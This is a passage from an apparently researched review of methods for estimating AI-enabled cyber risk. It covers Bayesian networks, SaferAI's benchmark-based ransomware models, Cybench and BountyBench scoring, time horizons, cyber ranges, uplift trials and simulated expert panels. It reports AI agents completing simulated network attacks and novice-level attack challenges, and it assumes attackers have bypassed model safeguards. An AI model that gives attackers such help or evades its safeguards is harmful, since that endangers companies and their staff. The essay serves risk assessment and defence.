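Before any test, the modeller thinks there is a 40% chance that a new AI system writes at expert level. An employee who receives an expert-level message opens it 54% of the time, and an ordinary one 12% of the time. The modeller thinks 70% of companies have strong filters, which let through 10% of malicious messages, and 30% have weak ones, which let through half. On average, 0.7 × 10% + 0.3 × 50% = 22% of messages arrive. The chance that an employee opens any given malicious email is therefore

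0.22 × (0.4 × 0.54 + 0.6 × 0.12) = 6.3%

The developer now runs a test. Systems that write at expert level pass it 90% of the time, but weaker systems also pass 20% of the time. The new system passes. Bayes' rule gives the revised chance that it writes at expert level:

(0.9 × 0.4) / (0.9 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.6) = 75%

The chance that an employee opens a malicious email rises by about half:

0.22 × (0.75 × 0.54 + 0.25 × 0.12) = 9.6%

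If the system had failed, the chance that it writes at expert level would have fallen to about 8%, and the chance that an email is opened to 3.4%. A developer using a simple pass mark would have treated the system as expert if it passed and harmless if it failed.

The result depends heavily on how often weaker systems pass. If they pass 60% of the time, the same test result raises the chance of an expert-level system only to 50%, and the chance of an opened email to 7.3%. Finding the right rate would require testing many systems whose real ability to deceive people is already known. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that there is no standard method for turning test results into probabilities. Modellers filling in this part of the network have much the same problem as SaferAI's experts, who have to infer success rates from benchmark tasks.

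### Questions the network can answer

A modeller can also use the network to work backwards. If an investigator learns only that an employee has opened a malicious email, the chance that the company had a weak filter rises from 30% to 68% in the small network, because weak filters let more malicious messages through. Jackson and colleagues call this diagnostic reasoning and would use it to find which combinations of events could lead to an intolerable risk.

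They would also change one variable at a time to see which matters most, and then several together to see their combined effect. If every company in the example had a strong filter, the chance of an opened email would be about 4.4% even after the system passed its test, lower than before the test. A government could use this comparison to decide whether to pay for better filters or press the developer for more safeguards.

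However, a network that leaves out an arrow can give a precise answer that is quite wrong. The small network assumes that filters stop expert-level and ordinary messages equally well. If AI-written messages also get past filters more easily, the network needs an arrow between the two variables, and strong filters would help less than the network predicts.

To monitor a threshold, Jackson and colleagues suggest a final variable with states such as low, medium, high and intolerable. A developer could then act when the probability of "intolerable" passed a certain level, although the researchers accept that society has to decide what counts as intolerable.

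### Limits and alternatives

The biggest practical difficulty is the number of probabilities a network needs. A variable with four states that depends on two other four-state variables needs 16 sets of probabilities. If it depends on five, it needs 1,024. SaferAI's human experts found it a lot of work to give 50 sets of estimates each, so asking people is not a practical way to fill in a network with variables like that. Modellers have to keep the network small or assume that some influences combine in a simple way. Jackson and colleagues expect researchers to begin with small or medium-sized networks for a few important thresholds. In their trials they found plenty of relevant information in published reports, but extracting and combining it would take much more work.

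Such a network is also hard to validate, because there are no datasets of intolerable AI risks to test it against. Jackson and colleagues suggest checks adapted from work on other networks based on expert opinion. Modellers could check whether the arrows match known sequences of attack, or whether the network would have predicted recent events from the information available beforehand. One such event they cite is the 2025 espionage campaign that Anthropic attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group, in which AI carried out 80% to 90% of the tactical work. Even a good network might have given that campaign only a 10% chance, so modellers would need many such events to judge whether a network is good.

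Someone also has to keep the network up to date. When attackers change their methods, the modeller may have to add variables or redraw the arrows as well as update the probabilities.

Jackson and colleagues admit that the sample threshold is vague in the way they criticise in the companies' versions, since it refers to a "rapid or dramatic shift" in the threat landscape. They argue that dividing the threshold into measurable variables removes the vagueness. That works for a variable such as the rate at which employees open emails, but somebody still has to decide how large a shift is dramatic before the network can be used to calculate the probability of one.

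Jackson and colleagues prefer Bayesian networks to three alternatives. They consider high, medium and low labels too subjective and too coarse to track small changes. Fault trees, the diagrams engineers use to trace how a system could fail, are good at finding root causes but harder to update. They argue that Monte Carlo simulation typically needs established historical data.

Their objection to Monte Carlo simulation is weak, because SaferAI runs one on distributions from expert judgment, with hardly any historical data on AI-assisted attacks. A modeller can also use Monte Carlo simulation to calculate the results of a Bayesian network, so the two methods are not really rivals. Their case for Bayesian networks in fields with little data is better, because researchers have already used them to study ship collisions and chains of accidents at industrial plants, where disasters are also rare.

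### How this differs from SaferAI's network

SaferAI also uses Bayesian networks. According to *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks*, it stores each scenario's baseline in one, and Jackson and colleagues cite that work as showing that the approach is useful. But SaferAI designed its calculation to run forwards, from a benchmark level to an expected annual loss, not to answer arbitrary questions such as how likely it is that AI helped an attacker who has just succeeded.

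The Berkeley design makes it easier to account for a change in defences. If a much better email filter came out, a modeller could update the filtering variable and recalculate. SaferAI's experts make their estimates with current defences in mind, so they would have to revise their estimates for every stage that the new filter affected. But SaferAI's forward calculation gives a loss in dollars, and the phishing network does not. An opened email may cost a company nothing, or it may lead to a ransomware attack. To estimate that loss, the Berkeley team would have to add the later stages of the attack and the resulting damage, which would require many of the numbers that SaferAI had to estimate.

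SaferAI's work is also much further along, with estimates for nine scenarios, while the Berkeley team has illustrated one part of one threshold. The two approaches may become more alike, because SaferAI's modellers are working on adding indicators beyond the two benchmarks they rely on. In the comments on *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, a person writing as one of the modellers says that this reliance is probably the main limitation of SaferAI's approach. The new indicators include analysis of transcripts and tests in cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising attacks.

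## Whether benchmark scores indicate what attackers can do

SaferAI's models and the Berkeley network both start from test results, but SaferAI's models depend on them more. They use a single score on Cybench or BountyBench to set almost every factor in an attack, including some that have little to do with either benchmark. Their estimates are therefore useful only if someone can convert a score into the right level of ability and an AI system at that level gives attackers the help the experts imagined.

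### Converting a score into a level

Finding a system's level would be easy if every system solved the tasks in order of difficulty and then stopped. The best BountyBench agent that SaferAI knew of in October 2025, OpenAI's Codex CLI running the o3-high model, had solved only tasks 3, 5, 29, 35 and 41, and SaferAI's sum of ranks put it level with a system that solves the 14 easiest of the 47. That rule gives some extra credit for hard tasks, but an agent that solved only task 47, the hardest of all, would count as having solved just the nine easiest. Other rules would put the Codex agent at very different levels:

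| Conversion rule | Level out of 47 |
|---|---|
| Hardest task for which the agent also solved every easier one | 0 |
| Number of tasks solved | 5 |
| SaferAI's sum of ranks | 14 |
| Hardest task solved | 41 |

The top row is closest to what SaferAI asked its experts to imagine, a system that reliably solves a task and everything easier. By that standard the agent had no measurable ability, because it never solved task 1. By the bottom row's standard, the agent would be close to saturating the benchmark. Murray and colleagues call their procedure imperfect and have no evidence that 14 is a better answer than 5 or 30.

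The level also depends on which part of BountyBench one uses. SaferAI chose the Detect tasks, where the agent has to find a flaw, as the hardest and most relevant. *BountyBench* (2025), which introduced the benchmark, reports that the best agent solved 12.5% of these in up to three attempts, while the best score on the Exploit tasks, where the agent knows which flaw to attack, was 67.5%. Detect may well be the better choice for espionage, but the gang in SaferAI's small-business ransomware model mostly uses known flaws that the victim hasn't patched, which looks much more like Exploit.

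### Whether the tasks fall in order

SaferAI had a language model rank the BountyBench tasks in four ways: by scoring their difficulty, by estimating how long a person would need, by repeatedly picking the easiest task left, and by repeatedly picking the hardest. SaferAI then merged the four rankings by giving each task points for its position in each one. A cybersecurity expert ranked some of the tasks as a check.

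The five solved tasks have an average rank of 22.6. Five tasks drawn at random would average 24, and the five easiest would average 3. Five tasks are too few to prove much, but they show no sign that the ranking predicts what this agent can do. The list also has 47 entries for a benchmark with 40 vulnerabilities, and the same description of a flaw in the MLflow software appears at both 31 and 45. If both entries are the same flaw, the ranking is off by as much as 14 places.

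Cybench's ranking is better because it comes from human solve times. Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved around 99% of the tasks that took the fastest team less than 21 minutes, 50% of those that took between 21 and 90 minutes, and 14% of the longer ones. Success falls gradually as the tasks get harder, whereas SaferAI's method assumes that it drops from near certainty to zero at some level of difficulty. One of SaferAI's three methods, which counts only the tasks that Sonnet 4.5 solved reliably, would have put it at an 11-minute task. The other two put it at the 43-minute task that the simulated experts' estimates use. Murray and colleagues describe the three methods as almost perfectly consistent, which overstates how well they agree.

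A task's difficulty may also be a poor measure of its usefulness to attackers. In SaferAI's workshop, the human experts thought a flaw in the web server Gunicorn, ranked 42nd by difficulty, might be more useful for breaking into a company than some harder tasks, because it was closer to the flaws that gangs exploit in such attacks.

### A mismatch over one task

SaferAI seems to have applied its rule wrongly to the human experts' estimates. According to its table of chosen tasks, the experts made estimates for only five BountyBench levels, those of the tasks ranked 3, 16, 31, 42 and 47. For the AI of October 2025, SaferAI used their estimates for "librechat", a flaw in the chat software LibreChat. SaferAI ranks this task 13th in the text, which would put it within the first 14, but 16th in the table.

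The full ranking includes five LibreChat tasks, at 7, 8, 13, 16 and 35. Number 13 is a denial of service, and number 16 lets an attacker delete files. The table describes the chosen task as file deletion, and Stanford AIMS Lab's *BountyBench* results page also lists a flaw involving file names and paths as LibreChat's first bounty. So 16 is probably correct, and somebody confused two LibreChat tasks.

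In that case SaferAI should have used the human estimates for task 3, the next level down that has them. The experts mostly thought that AI able to solve only the easier tasks would hardly help a gang break in, so their estimate for the AI of October 2025 would fall. But the mistake makes the comparison with the simulated experts fairer, because SaferAI used the simulated estimates for task 14, which is much closer to 16 than to 3. The bigger problem is that so few levels have human estimates that rounding down can take an AI system from 14 to 3.

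### What neither benchmark tests

Besides phishing, the benchmarks leave out negotiation, which matters in any attack that ends in a ransom demand. SaferAI's human experts disagreed more about whether the victim would pay than about most other probabilities, and many of them found it hard to infer anything about it from a hacking puzzle. Some argued that this inference used to be safer because earlier AI systems got most of their ability from training on huge amounts of text, which improved all their skills together. A system that was good at programming was usually also good at writing. Developers now train systems heavily on technical problems with checkable answers, which can improve coding without making a system more persuasive. If these experts are right, a high Cybench score is weaker evidence of skill in extortion than it was two years ago.

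SaferAI replies that ability on the benchmarks gives some indication of ability elsewhere, and that it wants better indicators. It would also like to use several benchmarks for each factor, but each added benchmark multiplies the number of estimates experts must make. Two benchmarks with five levels each give 25 combinations, so the ten factors in the ransomware model would need 250 sets of estimates instead of 50. Murray and colleagues suggest asking only about the combinations likely to matter, or adding a few underlying abilities that several benchmarks measure at once. Adding underlying abilities would bring their models closer to the Berkeley design.

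The benchmarks also have no defenders. An AI agent working on a Cybench task can fail a hundred times without anyone noticing, but the same trial and error inside a company may set off an alarm. SaferAI relies on the experts to account for this when they estimate each stage. It does not model new defences that use AI, because it thinks attackers will probably adopt AI faster than defenders. That may be true for a year or so, but leaving out these defences raises the estimates.

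### The objection from Lukošiūtė and Swanda

*LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* (Lukošiūtė and Swanda, 2025) argues that better capability tests would not be enough to measure risk. A test identifies a hazard but only partly indicates how often attackers might use it. The paper says adoption also depends on whether the AI cuts attackers' costs, lets them run more operations at once, takes little skill to use and gets past defences. The harm depends on who adopts it and whether it makes new kinds of attack possible or only makes existing ones cheaper. Lukošiūtė later co-wrote GovAI's estimate of total cybercrime losses, and Swanda is a co-author of SaferAI's report.

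Phishing is Lukošiūtė and Swanda's main example. Language models have written fluent emails since at least ChatGPT's release in November 2022, yet the FBI recorded no notable rise in phishing reports in 2023. An industry group that tracks phishing saw a gradual rise until March 2023 and then a sudden drop, which it attributed to the closure of a service that gave away domain names. Lukošiūtė and Swanda conclude that writing the email was probably never what held phishers back. They also cite Cormac Herley's argument that some scammers write implausible messages on purpose, so that only the most gullible people reply. If so, a test of how convincingly an AI system writes would not measure how much it helps phishers.

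The figures are old, and because they count attacks, they would not show an increase in how often attacks succeed. Lukošiūtė and Swanda also acknowledge that criminals may have been slow to adopt the technology. Their point about bottlenecks is still good, because an AI system can improve enormously at a step that was never hard for attackers.

SaferAI's models partly address the limits of capability tests by including the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage. But SaferAI infers most of these from the same benchmark scores. An expert estimating how many gangs will form once an AI system can solve benchmark task 31 is guessing about adoption, and the score is little help.

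Lukošiūtė and Swanda's alternative also has gaps. They wrote 100 realistic questions that an attacker might ask a chatbot, found that the chatbots usually complied and were moderately accurate, and judged the risk of this use to be moderate. None of the questions covered initial access or lateral movement, two of the five tactics where SaferAI estimated the largest gains.

### Cybench is saturated and BountyBench is out of date

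In October 2025, an AI system that could solve every task in both benchmarks was hypothetical. Six months later, Anthropic reported in its system card for Claude Mythos Preview that the model had solved all 35 Cybench tasks it was tested on, in all ten attempts at each. Anthropic no longer considers the benchmark informative enough about the best systems. AI World reports that Anthropic had already called Cybench saturated in the system card for an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, which solved all or nearly all of the tasks when given 30 attempts.

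Anthropic skipped five of the 40 tasks for technical reasons. If one of them was Randsubware, the task SaferAI uses for its top Cybench level, nobody has confirmed that the system reaches that level. But a system that succeeded in all 350 attempts at the other tasks would probably solve Randsubware too.

There seem to be no published BountyBench scores for any 2026 system. Vaughan's (2026) June comparison of security benchmarks still listed agents from 2025, and all ten agents on Stanford AIMS Lab's page are from 2025. Results on similar tests suggest that current systems would do far better than 12.5%. On CyberGym, which has 1,507 tasks that require reproducing known vulnerabilities, Mythos Preview scored 83%, up from 67% for Opus 4.6. Anthropic also says that Mythos Preview can find previously unknown flaws in real software with little human steering. But these results don't show whether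 it would solve all of BountyBench.

So only the Cybench half of SaferAI's "saturated" level has demonstrably arrived, and it matters less in the ransomware model than the BountyBench half. With the simulated experts' most likely values, moving only the Cybench factors from the October 2025 level to saturation raises lateral movement from 70% to 71%, impact from 82% to 84%, and the average damage by about 4%, which together raise the loss by about 7%. Moving only the BountyBench factors, which include the number of gangs and their attempts, roughly doubles the loss. Multiplying most likely values is too crude for estimating the total, but it gives an idea of the proportions. Running BountyBench on a current system would therefore be the most useful cheap improvement to this model.

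### What a saturated model can still distinguish

SaferAI's method gives the same estimate to every system that solves all the benchmark tasks. It would assign Claude Mythos Preview and any stronger successor the same chance of moving through a victim's network, even if their real chances differed greatly. These estimates are best read as minimums for such systems, assuming that more ability does not make attackers less effective.

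SaferAI can still use its models to compare scenarios, or stages within one scenario, at the saturated level. It can also use them to distinguish between weaker systems, which matters because attackers can download some of them and remove their safeguards. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that open systems trail closed ones by about 5.7 months.

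Two equally capable systems could pose different risks if their safeguards differ. Murray and colleagues suggest multiplying the estimated added loss by the probability that an attacker gets unrestricted access, which their current models set at 100%. In an invented example, if a system with unrestricted access would add $100 million a year to losses and attackers have a 20% chance of getting that access, the expected added loss is $20 million a year. As benchmarks saturate, this probability may become more informative than the scores.

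A test can stop being useful well before anyone reaches 100%. On Vals AI's *CyberBench v1.1* (2026), a test of finding and patching bugs that is unrelated to Cybench, the top nine systems all score between 75% and 80%. Tests can also be too hard to show progress. Irregular's *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks* reports that the best systems scored near zero on its hardest tasks until mid-2025 and about 60% by late autumn, so anyone watching only those tasks would have had hardly any warning.

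Giving credit for partial progress helps with both problems. ExploitBench, which Vaughan describes, breaks the exploitation of 41 bugs in Chrome's JavaScript engine into 16 steps, from reaching the faulty code to taking control of the program. Combining many tests can also help. According to a summary on jc-aiwiki, Epoch AI combined about 15 cyber benchmarks into one index and found Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the earlier trend, compared with two to three months for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Many early direct comparisons had made the two models look alike because they used nearly saturated tests.

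### Time horizons

Several groups now measure AI systems by the length of the tasks they can do. The method comes from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. Researchers find out how long each task takes a human expert and fit a curve for an AI system's chance of success. One simple version is

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where t is the time a human needs, β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the 50% time horizon, the task length at which the system succeeds half the time. If h is 3.2 hours and β is 1, the system succeeds 80% of the time on tasks of 48 minutes. Horizons for different success rates are therefore not comparable.

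In *Extending Cyber Task Horizons*, Peters (2025) looks back on his first study of this kind, from June 2025. That study used five benchmarks and estimated that the best systems had a 50% horizon of only six minutes, doubling about every five months. In the comments on an earlier write-up, Peters agreed that Cybench's human times are hard to compare with others. He had used them as the main reference for his other estimates, and thought this might be a large part of why his horizons came out so low.

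Lyptus Research, the Australian non-profit that grew out of this work, has since run a larger study with 291 tasks. According to 4o4 AI's *Import AI 452*, the tasks came from seven benchmarks, including Cybench and CyberGym, and ten offensive security professionals helped calibrate the task times. GPT-5.3 Codex and Claude Opus 4.6 had 50% horizons of 3.1 and 3.2 hours. Horizons had doubled every 9.8 months since 2019 and every 5.7 months since 2024.

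The horizon depends heavily on how much computation the system may use. When the researchers raised the limit for GPT-5.3 Codex from two million tokens (the units of text that a language model processes) to ten million, its horizon rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours, The Decoder reports. That increase equals about ten months of progress at the recent rate. A well-funded gang and a hobbyist using the same AI system may therefore have quite different levels of capability, but SaferAI's method assigns them the same level.

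The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) uses a stricter 80% horizon. In November 2025 it estimated that cyber horizons were doubling roughly every eight months, and by February 2026 it had revised this to 4.7 months, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded even this faster trend, but AISI's tasks have become too easy to measure precisely by how much.

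Time horizons would give SaferAI a scale with no upper limit, because experts could estimate what attackers would do with a horizon of a day or a month even before any such system or test existed. But measuring a system on that scale still requires tasks that are long enough. Horizon studies also have the same gaps as the benchmarks they use, and a task's length doesn't indicate whether it matters in a real attack.

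### Network ranges

Point Estimate's *How good is Mythos?* quotes AISI's explanation that capture-the-flag tasks test skills in isolation, while a real attack chains dozens of steps across several machines. AISI therefore also uses cyber ranges. One of them, "The Last Ones", has 32 steps. Mythos Preview was the first system to complete all 32, which it did in at least one of its ten attempts.

Ranges could supply some of the numbers that SaferAI now gets from experts. If an AI system reaches a company's servers in eight attempts out of ten and copies the files in five of those eight, its success rate at the second stage after completing the first is 62.5%. SaferAI's formula uses this kind of conditional probability, which a benchmark of separate puzzles cannot provide.

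Success rates on cyber ranges would mostly be too high as estimates for real attacks, because the ranges have had no active defenders. Anthropic concludes from its outside testers' results that Mythos Preview can carry out an entire attack by itself on at least small company networks with weak security. Such networks are fairly similar to those of SaferAI's small-business victims, but much less secure than a defence contractor's. The small businesses have sound basic protection but often no one watching for intruders.

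Mythos Preview also failed on a range that simulated industrial control systems. SaferAI's two infrastructure scenarios require the attacker to get from office computers into such systems, so a perfect Cybench score did not mean that an AI system could carry out those attacks in full. However, the failure may not reflect what current systems can do. According to The Decoder, a newer version of Claude Mythos has since cleared all of AISI's attack simulations. The ranges are therefore close to saturation too.

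### Trials with human attackers

AISI also commissioned RAND to run an uplift study, the kind of test that SaferAI considered ideal but too expensive. In *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 157 people of different skill levels to work with or without AI chatbots, which included GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Between September 2025 and January 2026, the participants attempted three simulated attacks from start to finish.

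Most differences between participants with and without AI were not statistically significant. On the easiest attack, the completion rate with AI was 18 percentage points higher among novices and 5 points higher among technical participants. Almost nobody completed the harder attacks, with or without AI. Novices who finished a challenge did so 2.2 times as fast with AI, but this too could have been chance. SaferAI assumes that attackers have bypassed the AI's safeguards, but half of the participants with AI had requests refused, so the trial measured less help than such attackers would get.

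A null result from a trial of this size cannot refute SaferAI's estimates. In the small-business ransomware model, late-2025 AI raises the chance of initial access from 60% to 66%. A trial would need about 1,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference that small, and this one had fewer than 80. Several gains of this size, multiplied together, can still add a lot to the expected loss.

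The findings were out of date within four weeks. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) gave the same challenges to Claude Code, an AI agent that can run commands by itself, using Claude Sonnet and Opus 4.6. It solved each challenge in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The researchers used simple prompts with no real cyber knowledge and stepped in only when a process got stuck.

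This was not another randomised trial, and no novices took part, so we can only infer that anyone who can install Claude Code could now do the same, though that inference is fairly safe for these challenges. The result also suggests that having to carry out a chatbot's advice themselves partly held back the earlier participants. A modeller who had set the uplift close to zero based on the first trial would have been badly wrong within months.

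Sperisen and colleagues want future tests to include defenders who can detect and counter an attack. Such tests cost much more, and the results depend on how skilled the defenders are. Modellers would still have to judge which real companies are defended that well before they could use the attack success rate from these tests in a risk model.

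## Whether experts can supply the numbers

Cyber ranges and trials can measure how much an AI system helps an attacker get into a simulated company, but not how many ransomware gangs there will be next year or how often each will attack. SaferAI therefore asks experts to estimate those numbers. It has done this with human experts twice, in a small pilot and in the study behind its small-business ransomware model.

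### The pilot

The pilot study, *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025), linked one benchmark to one step of an attack. In the scenario, a criminal group sends targeted phishing messages to a large American company, gets in and installs malware. In an earlier study, professional forecasters had estimated that such a group has a 25% chance of successfully developing and deploying the malware without AI. The pilot's experts estimated how that chance would change if the group had an AI system that could solve a particular Cybench task but nothing harder.

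The researchers invited 20 experts and 11 accepted. Two of them could not attend, two left after the first hour, and the researchers discarded the answers of two who had misread the question. The published table has answers from seven people for the two easiest tasks and from five for the other three.

The experts worked online in two groups. They had 15 minutes for each task: seven and a half to read a description and make a first estimate, five for discussion within the group, and two and a half to revise. The averages of their revised estimates are:

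| Cybench task | Fastest human team | Group A | Group B | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It Has Begun | 7 minutes | 28% | 27% | 28% |
| Network Tools | 42 minutes | 42% | 28% | 36% |
| Unbreakable | 123 minutes | 39% | 30% | 35% |
| Just Another Pickle Jail | 244 minutes | 58% | 33% | 48% |
| Frog WAF | 330 minutes | 72% | 38% | 58% |

Murray and colleagues estimate a 30% to 35% chance of success with the AI of early 2025, and a 40% to 65% chance with AI that saturates Cybench, which the best systems have since done.

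The two groups' estimates started almost equal and ended 34 percentage points apart. Group A argued that many criminal groups have limited technical skills, so AI that can solve hard technical problems would help them a lot. Group B argued that few criminals know how to use AI well, and that Cybench tasks are isolated puzzles, whereas developing real malware means dealing with many connected problems at once. The overall average for the hardest task is 58% partly because three of the five remaining experts were in Group A. With two from Group A and three from Group B, it would have been about 51%.

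Discussion seems to have widened the gap between the groups while narrowing the differences within them. On the fourth task, Group A's first estimates ranged from 40% to 60%, and its revised estimates from 55% to 60%. On the last task, a member of Group B wrote that the discussion had persuaded them to think less about a task's difficulty and more about whether it resembled a real network. The researchers had formed the groups by separating colleagues from the same organisation, so some experts might have given quite different numbers in the other group.

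Participants asked how well defended the company was, how long the attackers had, and whether the AI could solve the task every time or only once. The researchers had not specified any of this, and noticed that people assumed different answers. Some participants also felt pushed to raise their estimate for each new task because the tasks came in order of difficulty. Murray and colleagues concluded that scenarios need much more detail, and that more puzzles like Cybench's would not settle the argument between the groups. They thought uplift studies and other direct measurements might.

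### Nine experts and fifty questions

SaferAI's second study had a more detailed scenario and gave the experts much more time. Murray and colleagues approached 43 cybersecurity experts and describe the nine who agreed to take part as a convenience sample. People who agree to spend weeks thinking about AI and ransomware may take the threat more seriously than the 34 who didn't, although the bias could go the other way.

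Both studies followed the IDEA ("Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate") protocol, a kind of Delphi study. In the second study, each expert first worked through the 50 sets of estimates alone and wrote down their reasons. Under the protocol, experts give the lowest and highest plausible values, a best guess, and their confidence in the range.

Many surveys ask experts for a range at a set confidence level, such as 90%. The IDEA protocol lets experts choose a range and then state their confidence in it, which its developers believe reduces systematic errors in how sure people say they are. The stated confidence also makes ranges comparable. If two experts both say 40% to 80%, but one is 60% confident and the other 95%, SaferAI fits a wider curve to the first expert's answers.

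The nine experts then met in an online workshop moderated by superforecasters (people with very good records at predicting events). Under the protocol, the discussion is meant to clear up ambiguous wording and let the experts share evidence, and they do not have to agree. They then worked alone again to make their final estimates.

A few answers look like mistakes. One expert's estimate for a factor with AI was only a third of the baseline, and Murray and colleagues suspect that the expert ignored the baseline. Another expert gave the same estimate for every task linked to a factor, and may have been tired or may have believed that hacking ability makes no difference to that factor.

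### How far apart the experts were

The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of gangs or the damage per attack, than about probabilities. Their disagreement about quantities also grew as the benchmark tasks got harder, while their disagreement about probabilities stayed about the same.

Part of this pattern arises because a probability can't exceed 100%. The chance of initial access is 60% in the baseline, so it can rise by two-thirds at most, while the number of gangs has no upper limit. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that this could explain the whole pattern, in which case the experts may be no better at judging probabilities than quantities. Whatever the cause, if one expert expects 12 gangs and another 120, and they agree about everything else, their estimates of total expected loss differ by a factor of ten.

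Murray and colleagues also tested whether experts were less certain when they disagreed with the group. For each expert, they measured the width of the range in each answer and the distance between the best guess and the group's average, then calculated the rank correlation between the two. A correlation of 1 means that the further an expert's guess was from the average, the wider their range, while 0 means that the two were unrelated. The correlations ran from 0.08 to 0.8, with a mean of 0.38.

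An expert with a high score is coherent, meaning that their answer allows for the others being right, but is not necessarily accurate. Suppose eight experts say that AI will raise the number of gangs to about 15 and the ninth says 60, all with narrow ranges. The ninth expert's answer counts as incoherent, even if there turn out to be 60 gangs and the eight coherent experts were badly wrong. Murray and colleagues point out that all nine could be far from the truth.

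### What they disagreed about

The experts' reasons are more informative than the scores, because several of the disputes are about how criminals behave.

Experts disagreed about what stops people from becoming ransomware criminals. Some said the main barrier was getting accepted by an established operation, not technical skill. The ransomware group LockBit, for example, asked new affiliates for a deposit of one bitcoin. If connections and money are the limit, better hacking tools will produce few new gangs. Others expected newcomers to work independently using old, freely available ransomware code, especially in countries with weak policing. The first group replied that a gang also needs a reputation, because victims take a threat more seriously if they recognise the name behind it.

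A third view was that the number of gangs in the scenario could rise without anyone new turning to crime. SaferAI's baseline excludes roughly 190 capable groups because they use other methods or choose other victims, and some of them might switch to this attack if AI made it more profitable. Losses in the scenario would then rise by more than total losses from cybercrime, because some of the new attacks would replace ones the groups would otherwise have made elsewhere.

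When estimating the number of attempts, the experts mostly agreed about what AI could do but disagreed about what gangs would want. Finding flaws and writing code to exploit them takes up much of a gang's time, and AI can greatly reduce that time. But a gang that attacks three times as many companies may attract more attention from the police, an effect the experts found hard to quantify.

They also disagreed about how much AI would raise the average success rate at execution, the stage where attackers run their own program on the victim's computer. Some thought AI would raise the average by helping the weaker gangs. Others answered that a few criminals do most of the business. For instance, eight initial access brokers make 80% of all offers of stolen access, and the experts thought ransomware affiliates were probably similar.

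This dispute depends on which average people mean. Suppose eight weak gangs each make 50 attempts a year and succeed 20% of the time, while two strong gangs each make 800 attempts and succeed 70% of the time. If AI doubles the weak gangs' success rate, the average across gangs rises from 30% to 46%, but the average across attempts rises only from 60% to 64%. SaferAI multiplies the success rate by the number of attempts, so it needs the average across attempts. An expert picturing a typical gang would give a much larger uplift.

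The experts' doubts about whether hacking ability carries over to negotiation led them to also disagree about whether more victims would pay. Those who expected uplift said AI could search stolen files for the most damaging material and write better threats in languages the gang doesn't speak well. The sceptics said that payment depends on company policy, and that the professional negotiators who work with the police would be far better than any AI. They added that gangs already set the ransom at what a company can afford, since a larger demand may put it out of business.

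Much of this disagreement is about crime, so knowing more about AI would not resolve it. SaferAI looked for people who understood both AI and cybersecurity, and Murray and colleagues say there are few of them. Investigators who have studied how gangs recruit and why victims pay might improve estimates of the number of gangs and the size of ransoms more than another AI specialist would.

### Language models in place of experts

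SaferAI did not have the resources to repeat this process for the other eight scenarios, so it relied on its five simulated experts, all of them Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model had to break each benchmark task into steps, judge their difficulty, make a first estimate, examine what its range implied, and then give a final answer. SaferAI used a single round because showing the simulated experts one another's answers in a second round had not noticeably improved the estimates.

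In the small-business ransomware model, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average and never differed by more than 15%. Their estimates of quantities were often lower, by up to 70%. The total uplift was much larger in the human estimates, and could be more than ten times the simulated experts' total. Differences of this size can produce such a gap because the model multiplies the quantities together. In an invented example where the simulated experts' estimates are 70% lower for the number of gangs, 30% lower for attempts and 50% lower for damage, their total would be 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.5 = 10.5% of the human total.

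The close match on probabilities is not very impressive. The human and simulated experts both saw the baseline before answering, and many of the human experts expected AI to make little difference on the easier benchmark tasks, so a program that repeated the baseline would also have come close. A fairer test would compare the simulated experts with that program, but Murray and colleagues do not report that comparison.

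The simulated experts also varied less among themselves than the people did, and their ranges corresponded less consistently to how far their estimates were from the group's. Some of their estimates fell as the benchmark tasks got harder, which contradicts the question's premise that an AI able to solve a harder task can also solve all the easier ones. The simulated experts may have been judging how relevant the named task was to the attack and overlooking the easier ones. Murray and colleagues also suggest that the model might judge the tasks' difficulty better than they did in their own ranking. The human experts' combined estimates rose steadily, but the experts saw all the tasks side by side, which may have prompted them to keep their answers in order.

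None of this shows which set of estimates is more accurate. In earlier experiments, SaferAI found that its simulated experts resembled the more cautious human ones, so Murray and colleagues think the totals for the other scenarios may be too low. But the human average may be too high. A minority of very large estimates pulls it above at least three-quarters of the simulated losses.

### Testing the simulated experts

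In *Scalable Delphi*, Lorenz and Fritz (2026) tested language models on questions with known answers and then repeated both of SaferAI's studies. They used panels of five simulated experts, run mainly on GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1. Fritz also co-authored SaferAI's nine-model report.

For the questions with known answers, they showed a panel the scores of many AI agents on a cybersecurity benchmark and asked it to estimate one hidden score. Across BountyBench, Cybench and CyberGym, these two models' estimates correlated with the true scores at 0.91 to 0.98 and were off by about 4.5 to 6 percentage points on average. Guessing the average of the other scores gave errors of 12 to 20 points.

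When Lorenz and Fritz repeated the test without naming the agents or the benchmark, the correlation on Cybench fell from 0.97 to −0.22. Removing the agents' names accounted for most of the drop, so the models had mainly been using prior information about how capable each agent was. That is a sensible way to predict a benchmark score, but it provides little evidence about whether a language model can estimate how many criminals will take up ransomware.

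The simulated experts' ranges were also too unreliable to treat as confidence intervals. They contained the true score in only 39% to 80% of cases, depending on the benchmark.

When Lorenz and Fritz repeated the pilot, GPT-5.1's estimates differed from Group A's by 5 points on average. The two human groups differed from each other by 16.6 points, so GPT-5.1 was closer to Group A than Group B was, and must have been at least 11.6 points from Group B. A language model can therefore closely match one group of experts while disagreeing with another, and nobody knows which group was right. The models also gave much higher estimates than the human experts for the "Unbreakable" task, which the experts thought had a misleadingly long solve time.

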